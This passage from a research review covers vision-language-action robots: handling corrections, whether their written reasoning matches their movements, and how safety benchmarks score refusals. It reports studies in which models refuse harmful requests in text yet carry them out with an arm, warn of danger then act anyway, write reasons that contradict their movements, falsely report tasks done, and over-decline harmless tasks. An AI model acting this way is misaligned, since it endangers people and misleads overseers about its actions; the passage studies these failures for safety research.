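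The planner needed examples of people interrupting robots, which ordinary recordings don't contain. Shi and colleagues divided demonstrations into skills lasting one to three seconds and had a large VLM invent something a user might have said before each one. For a robot picking up lettuce, this could be a request to add lettuce to a sandwich.

Hi Robot was tested on clearing tables, making sandwiches and shopping for groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running judged whether each command suited the request and the scene. By this measure, Hi Robot was on average more than 40% more accurate than the same system with GPT-4o as its planner. When a user said "that's not trash", Hi Robot put down a bowl it had picked up. π0 on its own didn't react to corrections during the task.

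GPT-4o had no training on these robots, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of specialised data. A better test of the design is the comparison with a version of π0 that was trained on the same invented conversations but had no separate planner. That version often went back to clearing everything from the table. When a human expert chose the commands, π0 carried them out almost flawlessly, which suggests that most of the remaining errors came from the planner.

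Sources disagree about how quickly Hi Robot can respond. *VITA-E* describes it as having to finish its current step before a new instruction takes effect, while Shi and colleagues describe the planner as running immediately. Both could be true if the planner responds at once but the arm finishes the chunk it has started. The tests scored accuracy and progress but did not measure how long the movement took to change after a correction.

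Later work shows that a robot can understand a correction and still fail to carry it out. In *RoboThink* (2026), a robot that received a corrected instruction after three chunks of the wrong task completed the right one in only 7% of episodes. Its policy had rarely, if ever, learned to start from the position it was now in. When the robot first retraced its movements and then began the new task, success rose to 91%. Success was 56% when the robot waited for the planning model to notice the error before undoing it. *VITA-E*'s return to the starting position probably helps for the same reason. However, retracing can't undo effects such as spilled water, and the path back may be blocked if somebody has reached across the counter.

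Some corrections concern how the robot moves rather than what it should do. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) turns one sentence of feedback into a constant adjustment to a VLA's movements, without retraining it. This can fix a robot that repeatedly stops short or closes its gripper too early, but it can't send the robot to a different object, because the adjustment contains none of the sentence's information about the scene.

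The user can also be wrong, for example by telling the robot that a drawer is empty when the camera shows cutlery in it. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) deals with agents in text-based environments and treats a factual correction as a hypothesis until the agent's observations or a further check confirm or contradict it. That is sensible for a claim about a drawer, but a robot that treated "stop" the same way would keep moving while it looked for evidence.

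## Whether the robot's words match its movements

Some robots write out what they will do before they move. If a kitchen robot writes "the knife is on the counter, so move left" and its arm then goes left, a person watching will probably take the sentence as the reason for the movement. That may be wrong, because the network could have based the movement on the camera image and produced the sentence separately.

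### Writing out the reasoning before moving

Embodied chain of thought is text in which a robot model describes the scene and its plan before it outputs a movement. RT-2 (2023) wrote a one-line plan. In 2024, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues trained OpenVLA to write much more (*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*). Their model restates the task, lists a plan, names the current subtask and explains it. It then gives a direction such as "move left", followed by the positions of the gripper and the objects in the camera image.

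Other models wrote most of the training text. One described each scene, another drew boxes around the objects, and Gemini wrote the plans and explanations. The movement directions came from the arm's recorded motion, so they describe what the arm did next.

Zawalski and colleagues ran 314 trials per method with a real robot arm. The table gives success rates in percent. RT-2-X is a 55-billion-parameter model trained on more robot data.

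| Camera angle | OpenVLA | RT-2-X | Subtask reasoning only | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 44 | 47 | 48 | 66 |
| New | 30 | 48 | 48 | 64 |

Full reasoning accounts for the 28-point gain over OpenVLA, averaged over both angles. Reasoning about subtasks alone added 4 points at the familiar angle and 18 at the new one. The rest of the gain came from text about directions and positions, which most people would be less likely to call reasoning.

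Writing this text takes time because the model must generate about 350 tokens per step instead of 7. When Zawalski and colleagues kept the plan and subtask fixed for five steps at a time, the robot ran 24% faster and did at least as well in a test of 25 trials.

Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, investigated why the reasoning text helps. One possibility was that extra tokens give the network more computation per movement, but when they inserted meaningless tokens, average performance fell by 3.8%. Another was that learning to write the text teaches the network to notice useful things in the image. To test this, they left the reasoning out of some training examples, so that the finished model could act with or without it. Without writing out its reasoning, this model succeeded in 89.4% of trials on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated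 tasks. A model that always wrote out its reasoning reached 90.8%, and both beat an equivalent model never trained on reasoning.

Writing out the reasoning made more difference on a real arm than on LIBERO-90. The model that always wrote its reasoning did best but ran at about a third of the speed. A model that wrote none more often picked the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Chen and colleagues suspect that LIBERO-90 is narrow enough for a network to memorise the reasoning, while real scenes vary too much.

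The largest experiment so far also supports having robots act without writing out their reasoning. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a dataset of nearly 980,000 robot recordings with reasoning text, and a model called ERVLA that learns from the text but normally acts without writing any. ERVLA succeeded in 86.9% of trials on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 70.8% for a version that never saw the reasoning. The gain depended on a part of the training in which the backbone proposes and ranks candidate movements, without which success was 61.9%. On real robots, ERVLA averaged 55%, compared with 53% for π0.5.

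The same researchers tested each kind of text separately, on a model that did write its reasoning before moving. Its baseline success rate on VLABench, a harder simulated benchmark, was 19.0%. Used alone, descriptions of the next movement added 4.1 percentage points and the gripper's planned path added 4.8, while goals, plans and subtasks each lowered success slightly. All of them together added 8.2 points. These results are closer to what Zawalski and colleagues found at the familiar camera angle than to what they found at the new one, where subtasks alone helped a good deal.

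More text did not always help. Pretraining this model on reasoning from four large datasets lowered its VLABench score by up to 3.6 points. The researchers blame errors in the automatic labels, because a model that writes a wrong position then bases its movement on it.

### Useful text, matching text and text that causes movement

These experiments show that reasoning text can make a robot more successful. They can't show that the text guides the arm, because ERVLA produces no text when it runs silently. A bystander who reads the text needs to know two more things, each requiring a different test.

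| Property | What has to be true | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | The robot succeeds more often because of the reasoning | Train or run the model with and without it |
| Agreement | The robot does what its text describes | Compare the text with the movement |
| Causation | The text affects which movement comes out | Change the text and see whether the movement follows |

A model's stated reasons are faithful to the extent that they reflect what caused its movement. Even without faithfulness, agreement between a robot's words and movements is valuable, because text that reliably predicts the movement lets a person step in. The worst disagreement would be a robot refusing a dangerous order aloud and then carrying it out.

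Words and movements can agree often without any connection between them. If a robot chooses between two drawers, its text might name the right one 90% of the time and its arm might go to the right one 90% of the time. Even if the two choices were independent, they would match in

$$0.9\cdot0.9+0.1\cdot0.1=82\%$$

of attempts. In a real network, both outputs depend on the same image, so a bad camera angle can mislead them together, and agreement would be higher still.

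### Driving models that improved without better reasoning

Cars are a convenient place to study the problem, because researchers can compare a planned path with the one a human driver took. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, examined Alpamayo, a family of driving models from Nvidia that write their reasoning and then output a path. They compared a version that had learned from annotated demonstrations with one that had also gone through reinforcement learning. For each version, they measured the average distance between the planned points $a_t$ and the expert driver's points $a_t^\star$:

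$$\text{path error}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert a_t-a_t^\star\rVert$$

An annotator then read both versions' reasoning for 200 samples and judged whether the two differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Sideways error fell most reliably when the later version's reasoning was better. But the paths also often improved when neither version's reasoning fitted the scene, and when the annotator preferred the earlier version's.

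So a model can drive better without explaining itself better. But splitting the 200 samples this way leaves small groups, and Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive. The comparison also can't show that the reasoning had no effect, because nobody changed the reasoning text to see whether the driving would change.

### Five links from the camera to the path

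Foutter and colleagues next built a critic, a model that checks another model's output. They named it Pinocchio. It treats an answer as a chain that runs from the camera image to a description of the scene, a justification, a named manoeuvre such as "yield", and finally a path. It checks five links:

1. The description fits the image.
2. The justification follows from the description.
3. The manoeuvre follows from the justification.
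4. The path carries out the manoeuvre.
5. The path also fits the justification.

The fifth link catches paths that match the named manoeuvre but not the reason given for it. For instance, a car that keeps its lane at full speed matches "keep lane" but not "slow down for the cyclist ahead".

An answer passes only if every link holds, so small error rates add up. If each link holds 95% of the time and failures are independent, all five hold in

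$$0.95^5\approx77\%$$

of answers. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 75%, if no two failures ever occur in the same answer, to 95%, if they always occur together.

In practice, failures seem to occur together. In the best planner that Foutter and colleagues trained, the five links held in 69.2%, 86.4%, 97.3%, 82.5% and 71.1% of answers. If failures were independent, only 34% of answers would be fully consistent, but the reported figure is 61.4%. This overlap is plausible because a single bad path can break both the fourth and fifth links.

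To train the critic, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro label each link in a large set of answers as consistent or inconsistent. To check the labels, four people labelled 100 answers, and Gemini's labels matched the majority's in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train planners on about 100,000 driving scenarios from the United States and tested them on about 20,000 from Germany.

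| What the training rewarded | Path error | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Reasoning that a VLM judged to match the expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Accurate paths and the critic's approval | 4.32 | 61.4% |

The critic raised consistency by 4 percentage points over the planner rewarded for expert-like reasoning and by 18 over the one rewarded only for accurate paths, but path error was about 4% higher than the path-only planner's. The critic helped most with the two links that involve the path. The planner rewarded for expert-like reasoning was better at describing the scene and justifying its decision.

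This evidence is weakened because Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and scored the finished planners. A planner trained this way may learn to match Gemini's labels as well as to be consistent. The human check covered answers from before this training, so people would have to judge the final planners' answers to find out whether this happened.

In a further test, Gemini edited hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming cars into 66 of the German scenes. It then judged whether each planner's reasoning and path responded to the hazard, and whether the two responses matched. The critic-trained planner gave matching responses in 7.6% of scenes and a version of Alpamayo did so in 4.6%. Foutter and colleagues' figure of 1.6 times comes from these rates, but they represent only about five scenes and three scenes, a difference that could easily be chance.

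When path and reasoning were scored separately, the critic-trained planner's path responded to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes and its reasoning in only 18.2%. If there was one answer per scene, the path responded to the hazard in at least nine scenes where the reasoning did not. The opposite also occurred in the other models. In one scene with a cyclist, the planner trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down and then sped up.

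### Changing the words to see if the movement follows

A planner could pass all five checks and still choose its path without using its reasoning. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this and prove only that a planner whose reasoning produces its path will pass every check if the checker makes no mistakes.

Evidence of causation has to come from an intervention, in which the experimenter replaces the model's text and leaves everything else alone. In the notation of causal inference, the question is whether

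$$p\big(a\mid \mathrm{do}(z=z'),\,o\big)$$

changes with $z'$. Here $a$ is the movement, $o$ is what the robot observes, and $\mathrm{do}(z=z')$ means that somebody has overwritten the text $z$ with $z'$. If the kitchen robot writes "left drawer" and an experimenter changes this to "right drawer", an arm that depends on the text should go right. If it still goes left, the sentence was at most a commentary. Foutter and colleagues' strict definition goes further and requires the text to be the only route from the image to the movement.

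Researchers already apply such tests to models that produce only text. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) corrects wrong intermediate steps or alters right ones in tasks where a fixed rule turns the steps into an answer, such as adding up the points in a marking scheme, so the researchers know exactly which answer should follow each edit. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) counts a step as causal only if the answer switches to a specific target set in advance. Tests on robots need this stricter standard too, because strange text might make an arm fail even when the arm isn't following what the text says.

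In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) intervened on DeepThinkVLA, a robot model with 2.9 billion parameters that writes new reasoning before every chunk of ten actions. They tested it in LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene and only the words determine which task to do. A program swapped object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". Each row of the table covers 600 simulated episodes, and success always means completing the original task.

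| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written by the model from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

The important comparison is between the last two rows, where the robot has the same wrong instruction and starting scenes, and only the reasoning differs. Correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 points, with gains in all ten tasks. Nothing else in the input named the original task, so the reasoning text must have influenced the arm.

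But the text was far from the only influence on the robot's movements. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct reasoning would bring the success rate to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but it stayed 38 points below. When the instruction was right but the reasoning named the wrong objects, the robot still completed the original task in about three-quarters of episodes, although anyone reading its text would have expected it to do something else.

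The method of inserting text differed slightly from the way the model normally passes on its own reasoning, which may have changed the size of the effects. The main score also doesn't show whether robots that failed the task were following the swapped names. Trinh and colleagues watched five episodes with altered reasoning, and in the two that failed, the robot went for the object named in the altered text. This is suggestive, but five episodes are too few to show how often it happens.

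Zawalski and colleagues' robot succeeded 32% of the time on its hardest tasks. Its success rate rose by 48 percentage points when a person could interrupt once per attempt with a remark such as "the cup is tall" and ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to match. OpenVLA and RT-2-X received the same kind of correction through their instructions and gained less.

Driving models seem to depend less on their text. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained several models on about 50,000 real traffic scenes. Removing the reasoning from training hardly changed the models' plans, but removing information about the car's motion and route made them much worse. A model with no images or reasoning planned as well as one with everything. Reinforcement learning meant to strengthen the link between reasoning and plan did little to change this.

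Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product, but their comparison supports a slightly weaker claim. They trained separate models with and without reasoning instead of editing one model's text, and a model trained with reasoning may use it even if another can plan without it. While planning, their models paid more attention to the car's motion and route than to the reasoning, but attention doesn't prove influence either.

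The difference between the robot arm and the cars may come from how much the other inputs reveal. A car's speed and recent path largely determine its next few seconds. In LIBERO-Goal, the scene fits ten different tasks, so the robot needs the words to identify which one is meant. In earlier tests on all four LIBERO task sets, Trinh and colleagues found that altered reasoning lowered scores by 19.3 points in LIBERO-Goal but only 3.2 to 6.2 in the others, where the scene reveals more. If this explanation is right, a robot's text is least likely to guide its movements in routine situations, where people will also be most used to trusting the text.

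### Checking the movement against the plan

Builders can also enforce agreement between the robot's words and movements while it is working. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0 with the OneTwoVLA recipe so that it switches between writing plans and moving. On familiar tasks the plans were always right, and most failures came from the movements. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese.

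Their method, called SEAL, has the model propose ten different movement sequences for each new plan. Copies of the simulator play each one out, and GPT-4o compares the resulting picture with the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that GPT-4o approves. If each proposal independently has a 30% chance of doing what the plan says, at least one of ten will do so with probability

$$1-0.7^{10}\approx97\%$$

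The actual gains are smaller because proposals from one model tend to share the same mistakes and GPT-4o sometimes misjudges the picture. Wu and colleagues report an 8% improvement on familiar tasks and up to 15% on new combinations of familiar skills. With a changed camera angle and background, SEAL succeeded in only 45% of trials, though this was the best result of the four methods they tested.

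SEAL also lets the text of the plan influence the arm through the checker, GPT-4o, which it may not have done before. Even if the network's movements didn't depend on its plan, changing "soup" to "butter" in the plan would change which movements GPT-4o approves. This makes the plan a better forecast for a bystander, although SEAL enforces the plan whether it is right or wrong.

Wu and colleagues report a time of 347 milliseconds for ten proposals and name the GPT-4o queries as the main bottleneck. Reliance on a simulator is a larger obstacle to using the method outside the laboratory. All the tests ran in simulation, where an exact copy of the scene can show what each movement will do. A robot in a real kitchen would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of the room, and prediction errors could let a bad movement through.

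### Robots that write reasoning but can't converse

Most of these experiments did not use combined models. Zawalski and colleagues say that their main model could no longer answer questions after robot training. They also trained a version on three parts robot data to one part image-text data, which counts as a combined model because it could still chat. It succeeded in 56% of 106 trials, compared with 69% for the main model, a difference of borderline statistical significance. But it took a Coke can to Taylor Swift's picture in all four attempts, while the main model failed all four.

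DeepThinkVLA, ERVLA and Chen and colleagues' models were built and tested as robot policies. Foutter and colleagues, like Song and colleagues, tested their driving models as planners. Wu and colleagues' robot writes plans but wasn't tested in dialogue. DiffusionVLA showed that templated reasoning can preserve a little language ability during robot training, but filling in the same fields before each movement is very different from conversation.

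A robot's answer to a question about its movement is a different output from the reasoning it wrote before moving. When the woman asks "Why did you open that drawer?", the robot writes its answer after the movement, so the answer can't have caused it. At best, the answer reports the cause accurately, and a π0-style model has to reconstruct that cause from the images and its earlier text. An intervention test on the earlier reasoning doesn't show whether this later answer is right.

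### False reports that a task is done

A robot may also say that it has put the knife away when the knife is on the floor. None of Pinocchio's five links would catch this, because they concern a planned movement and not its result.

Wu and colleagues' robot shows how such an error could arise. Its text has a field for what it has already done, and it learned to fill this in from recordings that excluded failed attempts. Every grasp in those recordings was followed by text saying that the grasp had succeeded, so a model could learn to write this whenever the arm has made a grasping motion. Wu and colleagues don't report how often that happened. OneTwoVLA's training included moments when the robot had made an error, which should make this less likely.

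These models still have difficulty recognising whether a task has succeeded. The *VITA-E* robot and VLM2VLA couldn't do it reliably, although PaLM-E did better after training specifically for it.

The value of a report also depends on how hard the task is. If a robot succeeds with probability $s$, says "done" after a share $h$ of its successes and after a share $f$ of its failures, the chance that a "done" is true is

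$$\frac{s\,h}{s\,h+(1-s)\,f}$$

Suppose a robot reports success after 95% of its successes ($h=0.95$) and 40% of its failures ($f=0.4$). About 90% of its success reports are correct on a task where it succeeds 80% of the time, but only about half are correct on a task where it succeeds 30% of the time. Someone who learned to trust these reports on easy tasks would be badly misled on hard ones.

Lowering $f$ helps most, and this requires evidence that doesn't come from the robot's own plan. The robot could look into the drawer after closing its gripper, or check whether the gripper still senses the knife's weight. A separate model that receives only images from before and after the action, as in VLM2VLA, can't be misled by the robot's plan, though it can still misread the images.

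### What explanations do to people's trust

Zawalski and colleagues show that readable reasoning can help a person find a fault. When their robot failed to pick up a screwdriver, its text showed that it had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver. They measured how much human corrections helped the robot, but not whether people's trust in it became more accurate. Foutter and colleagues call their planner more trustworthy based on Gemini's scores, without asking passengers.

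These experiments don't show how a robot's explanations change people's trust. To test this directly, researchers could show two groups of people the same attempts by the same robot, give explanations to only one group, and let everyone press a stop button. If 20 of 100 attempts are heading for a mistake, good explanations should lead people to stop more of those 20 without stopping more of the other 80. A questionnaire about trust couldn't show this, since fluent explanations might raise confidence in good and bad attempts alike.

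Such a test should also include explanations that don't match the movement. DeepThinkVLA often acted correctly even when its altered text named the wrong object, so a person who believed the text would have stopped it for no reason. It is more dangerous when the text names the right drawer but the arm takes the knife somewhere else. An experimenter could vary how often this happens and measure how long people take to start watching the arm instead of relying on the words.

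## Refusing harmful requests in words and in movement

A robot built on a chat model trained to decline harmful requests can refuse a request aloud and still carry it out, which its builders might not expect. Suppose a robot receives 100 harmful requests and refuses 90 of them in words, but its arm still carries out 30 of those 90. If it also openly obeys the other 10, it carries out 40 harmful requests in total.

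| | Arm doesn't do it | Arm does it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses in words | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Agrees in words | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A test that reads only the robot's text reports that it is 90% safe, but only 60 of the 100 requests end safely. If $r$ is the share of requests that the robot refuses in words, and $m$ is the share of those refusals that the arm ignores, the physically safe share is

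$$r(1-m)=0.9\cdot\left(1-\tfrac{1}{3}\right)=0.6$$

A text test measures $r$ and leaves $m$ unknown. The formula assumes the robot succeeds at everything it agrees to do. A clumsy robot also fails at some harmful tasks, which can make it look safer than it is.

### Why a refusal in words may not stop the arm

Refusal training makes sentences such as "I can't help with that" more probable after a harmful request. A model controlling a robot may be unable to produce such a sentence. RT-2's software allowed only action tokens when the prompt was a robot task, and an action expert outputs a chunk of movement whatever the request. To refuse, the model would have to output actions that keep the arm still or withdraw it, which refusal training in text doesn't teach. Ordinary robot training doesn't either, because the demonstrations contain almost no instructions that the robot should refuse.

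Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, tested how much refusals depend on the form of the answer. They collected 15,401 harmful questions about pictures and asked each one twice, once for an answer in words and once for a point or box on the picture. Some came from ASIMOV-2.0, a robot safety benchmark, including one about which object to put on a fast conveyor belt so that it rolls off and injures somebody. A model declined to answer that question in words but drew a box around an object when asked for coordinates. On the ASIMOV-2.0 questions, five vision-language models refused an average of 43.8% of requests for words and 12.7% of requests for coordinates.

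The researchers then fine-tuned one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, on different sets of refusals. The table gives the percentage of requests it refused.

| Refusals in the training data | Direct harm, words | Direct harm, coordinates | ASIMOV-2.0, words | ASIMOV-2.0, coordinates | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 78.0 | 9.7 | 45.7 | 4.9 | 15.3 |
| Only to requests for words | 86.5 | 1.8 | 63.4 | 3.0 | 27.3 |
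| Only to requests for coordinates | 95.6 | 94.2 | 84.8 | 71.3 | 55.0 |
| Both | 92.9 | 96.5 | 79.9 | 68.9 | 24.7 |

Training the model on more refusals from ordinary conversation made it slightly more willing to give harmful coordinates. Training it on refusals to requests for coordinates improved both its conversational answers and its responses to coordinate requests, even on the ASIMOV-2.0 questions, which were not in the training data. But on their own, the coordinate refusals also made the model refuse 55% of the harmless requests in a separate test.

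In another version of the experiment, the model learned to draw a meaningless box in the corner of the picture when it refused, similar to a robot holding its arm still. This worked about as well. Pointing at an object is much simpler than moving it, but the experiment is good evidence that a model needs to be trained to refuse in the same setting where it will be used.

### Refusals before and after robot training

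No published study seems to have counted a model's refusals before and after robot training. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) comes closest. Karne and Balaji wrote instructions that pair an ordinary kitchen task with a reason, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. They then fitted linear probes to test how well a network's internal activity separates harmful instructions from harmless ones. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful instruction above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

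A probe for harmful intent was almost perfect on PaliGemma, the VLM inside π0.5. On π0.5 itself, the probe's score was 0.20 lower when the reason given only implied harm and 0.03 lower when it stated the harm bluntly. The corresponding drops between OpenVLA-OFT and the VLM it came from were 0.27 and 0.14. Robot training therefore seems to make harmful intent harder to read from the network, especially when the wording is subtle.

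This does not directly test refusals. Word counts alone separated the two groups of instructions nearly as well as the original models did, so the probes may have picked up vocabulary as well as harm. The information may also survive in a form that a linear probe can't detect. PaliGemma's developers built it for fine-tuning on particular tasks, not for chat, so π0.5 may have had few refusals to lose.

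The reason attached to an instruction made little difference to π0.5, which completed the task in 97.1% of trials with a harmless reason and 95.4% with a bluntly harmful one. OpenVLA-OFT completed none of its 560 trials with a reason attached, harmful or harmless, because it couldn't handle the longer instruction. It would therefore have scored as perfectly safe on a test that counted only completed harmful tasks.

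*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mistake by pairing each dangerous task with safe ones that need nearly the same movements. A robot might put a power bank on a tray in one version and on a stovetop in the other. Four VLAs trained only on the safe versions got better at the dangerous tasks as they got better at the safe ones. By the end of training, π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones in simulation. In 61% of the dangerous trials, it reached the position just before the harm would occur.

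A real arm controlled by π0 behaved similarly. It succeeded in handing something dangerous to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin, in 82% of trials, compared with 89% for harmless versions of the task.

To find out how robot training affects refusals, researchers would need a chat VLM that refuses reliably. They could test its refusals in words, train it on robot data, and then test its refusals again in both words and movement. ChatVLA and VLM2VLA would be reasonable candidates because they kept most of their language ability, but the benchmarks they did well on don't measure refusals.

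### Chat models that refuse in conversation and comply with an arm

A general chat model may fail to refuse harmful requests when it controls a robot, even if it has had no robot training that could have made it forget how to refuse. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven such models five dangerous tasks from a benchmark called RoboHarm, including stabbing a doll, putting a can of compressed air on a burner and placing a lithium power bank in water.

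When answering in text, the models refused 73% of the harmful requests. When they controlled the gripper of a simulated robot, they refused 19%, and giving them a list of the objects on the table didn't raise that rate. Six of the models used the same controls on a real robot and refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

Sun and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. Often a model didn't recognise the object. GPT-6 Sol, for example, never identified the doll. In other cases a model identified the object but didn't work out the consequences. The transcripts of the 174 runs in which a model went along with the burner task contain no mention of pressure, fire or an explosion, although the same models mention these dangers when asked in text. In three attempts GPT-5.6 Sol identified the doll and stabbed it anyway. Stabbing a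 doll is harmless, but the model had refused to do it in every text test.

The text responses weren't always safe either. The two Claude models agreed to every ordinary text request about the doll, so the size of the gap depends on the task and the model.

Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, suggests that the software around the model is part of the problem. In his tests, GPT-6 Astra controlled a cheap arm in a loop that prompted it for the next movement towards the user's goal. The prompt allowed it to give up only if the goal was impossible. Astra attempted all 15 harmful trials, such as putting a knife in a toy basket, and completed four. Danger to a person or pet came up in only 3 of 464 calls to the model.

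Before any movement, Grover also asked Astra whether it would carry out the instruction. Astra declined all 15 harmful instructions and accepted all 15 harmless ones. This check requires one extra call and no new training. But 15 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate as low as 80%, and Grover ran the check on recorded pictures, not in a working control loop. The question may also prompt the model to consider safety, and a plain safety reminder in the instructions might do that equally well.

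Researchers have used attacks to make robots controlled by language models cause harm. Refusal rates measured without such attacks therefore probably overstate how safe a robot would be around someone determined to misuse it.

### Harm that nobody intends

A woman who asks a kitchen robot for a knife means no harm, but the robot could cut her by handing it over blade first. The robot should simply turn the knife around instead of refusing. In *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues give the similar example of handing a hot cup of coffee to a child.

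*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested harmless instructions in dangerous scenes. In one of the 11 tasks, somebody asks the robot to clear a knife off a cutting board, and the only free space is a child's toy box. Each task has six settings, ranging from a chat question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm. In all six, the model has enough information to notice the danger.

On average across six models, 14% of dangerous trials ended in the harmful action in chat, compared with 47% with the simulated arm. The three open-weight models accounted for the whole increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate rose from 2% to 80%. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% in every setting, and the two GPT models never exceeded 10%.

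This is hard to reconcile with RoboHarm, where every model refused less once it controlled a robot, including GPT-6 Astra, which was also tested in SayDo. One difference is that Alt's robot had a command for speaking to the person in charge, so a model that noticed a danger had an obvious way to report it. Alt's models also used ready-made commands such as "pick" and "pour", while most of RoboHarm's models set gripper or joint positions directly. Ready-made commands can't be the whole explanation, since RoboHarm's models refused only 25% of requests when they wrote code with such commands. Running the RoboHarm tasks with Alt's commands would help to explain why the results differ.

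In 73% of the harmful trials in SayDo, the model pointed out the danger and then acted anyway. In one of them, DeepSeek's model noted that mixing two chemicals would release chlorine gas, decided to mention this in its final report, and then poured the chemicals. These trials are the nearest real counterpart to the 30 cases in the invented example, although the models gave warnings rather than refusals.

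Alt also let the person in charge insist after a refusal, without adding information about the danger. Models gave in in 10% of such cases in chat and 22% when they controlled a robot, usually after a simple reassurance. When the scene offered a safe way to do the task, models took it in 55% of single-answer trials but only 29% of trials in which they controlled a robot step by step.

The GPT models had the opposite problem. They declined or stopped to ask in 84% of the step-by-step trials that had a safe option. They left 20% and 28% of the completely harmless tasks undone, compared with 9% to 12% for the other models, although failed commands account for some of this. The figures for individual models are rough because the tests used only 11 tasks and one simulated arm.

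### What the safety benchmarks score

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the original ASIMOV benchmark, which covers 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions, based partly on hospital injury reports. The benchmark tests whether a model judges a situation correctly, without moving a robot.

ASIMOV-2.0 adds questions about the limits of a particular robot. In an example from *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), each arm can carry 10 kg, so the robot must use both arms for anything heavier, and the model answers by pointing at objects. In other questions, the model is shown a video and must identify the last moment at which somebody could have prevented an injury. According to *ARC* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all broke the robot's constraints at least 30% of the time. Those models date from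 2025, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

Google's latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026 and tests a planner that directs a VLA. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), it covers decisions to stop or continue and whether the VLA can carry out the planner's instructions, but not faults that occur at set times during a task. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 made large gains on two other safety benchmarks, and that it halted a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear.

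In its model card, Google DeepMind (2026) rates ER 2 about level with Gemini 3.5 Flash at following content policies for text. In Shayegani and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash refused only 3.7% of the ASIMOV-2.0 requests for coordinates. ER 2 may refuse more of these, but a good score on text policies doesn't show that it would.

*SafeAgentBench* (2024) scores plans, and in its original results the best of nine planners built on GPT-4 rejected only 10% of the dangerous tasks. Five rejected none, and one planner completed 69% of the dangerous tasks. Later methods do much better. *MADRA* (2025) reports that its method, in which several models debate the risk of a request, rejected 92% of dangerous instructions while completing 73% of safe tasks.

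| Benchmark | What it scores |
|---|---|
| ASIMOV | Judgements about written and pictured situations |
| ASIMOV-2.0 | Text answers, points on pictures and moments in videos |
| ASIMOV-Agentic | A planner's decisions and its calls to a VLA |
| SafeAgentBench | Plans for a simulated home |
| RoboHarm | Text, and what a simulated or real arm does |
| SayDo | Text, plans, and what happens to objects in a simulator |
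| HazardArena | Movements of a simulated or real arm |

Only the last three can detect when a robot refuses or warns in words and then moves anyway. RoboHarm and SayDo mostly compare separate text and robot trials, so they don't measure $m$ directly. A benchmark for combined models would have to record what the robot says and what its arm does in the same trial.

### Teaching a robot to refuse

The most direct remedy is to add refusals to the robot's training data. Chen and colleagues generated demonstrations in which the arm approaches the objects after a dangerous instruction and then returns to its resting position. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary demonstrations. On the real arm, this training reduced the number of dangerous trials π0 completed from 198 of 500 to 2. Its average success on safe tasks hardly changed, at 47.4% compared with 46.0%.

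That is a very large effect with little measured downside, apart from having to generate and train on twice as many demonstrations. But the training and the tests appear to cover the same kinds of danger, so the robot may have learned which instructions to avoid without learning why they are dangerous. In simulation, most of the remaining failures involved safe and dangerous tasks that looked alike, such as handing different things to a baby.

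A robot that has learned not to start a task may still finish one already under way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, let an ordinary policy begin a forbidden task, then switched to a policy trained not to do it. Some of the trained policies never turned on a stove from the starting position, but turned it on every time when they took over halfway. Others did not finish their task but dropped the bottle they were holding.

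Liu and colleagues therefore trained a policy to hold still at every stage of the forbidden task, keeping the arm in place and the gripper open or closed as it was. The same training run also included the usual movements for other tasks. After a switch, the forbidden task succeeded in 1.3% of trials, compared with 99.7% for the original policy, and the robot dropped nothing. Success on two sets of permitted tasks fell slightly, from 99.2% to 96.9% and from 94.2% to 93.1%.

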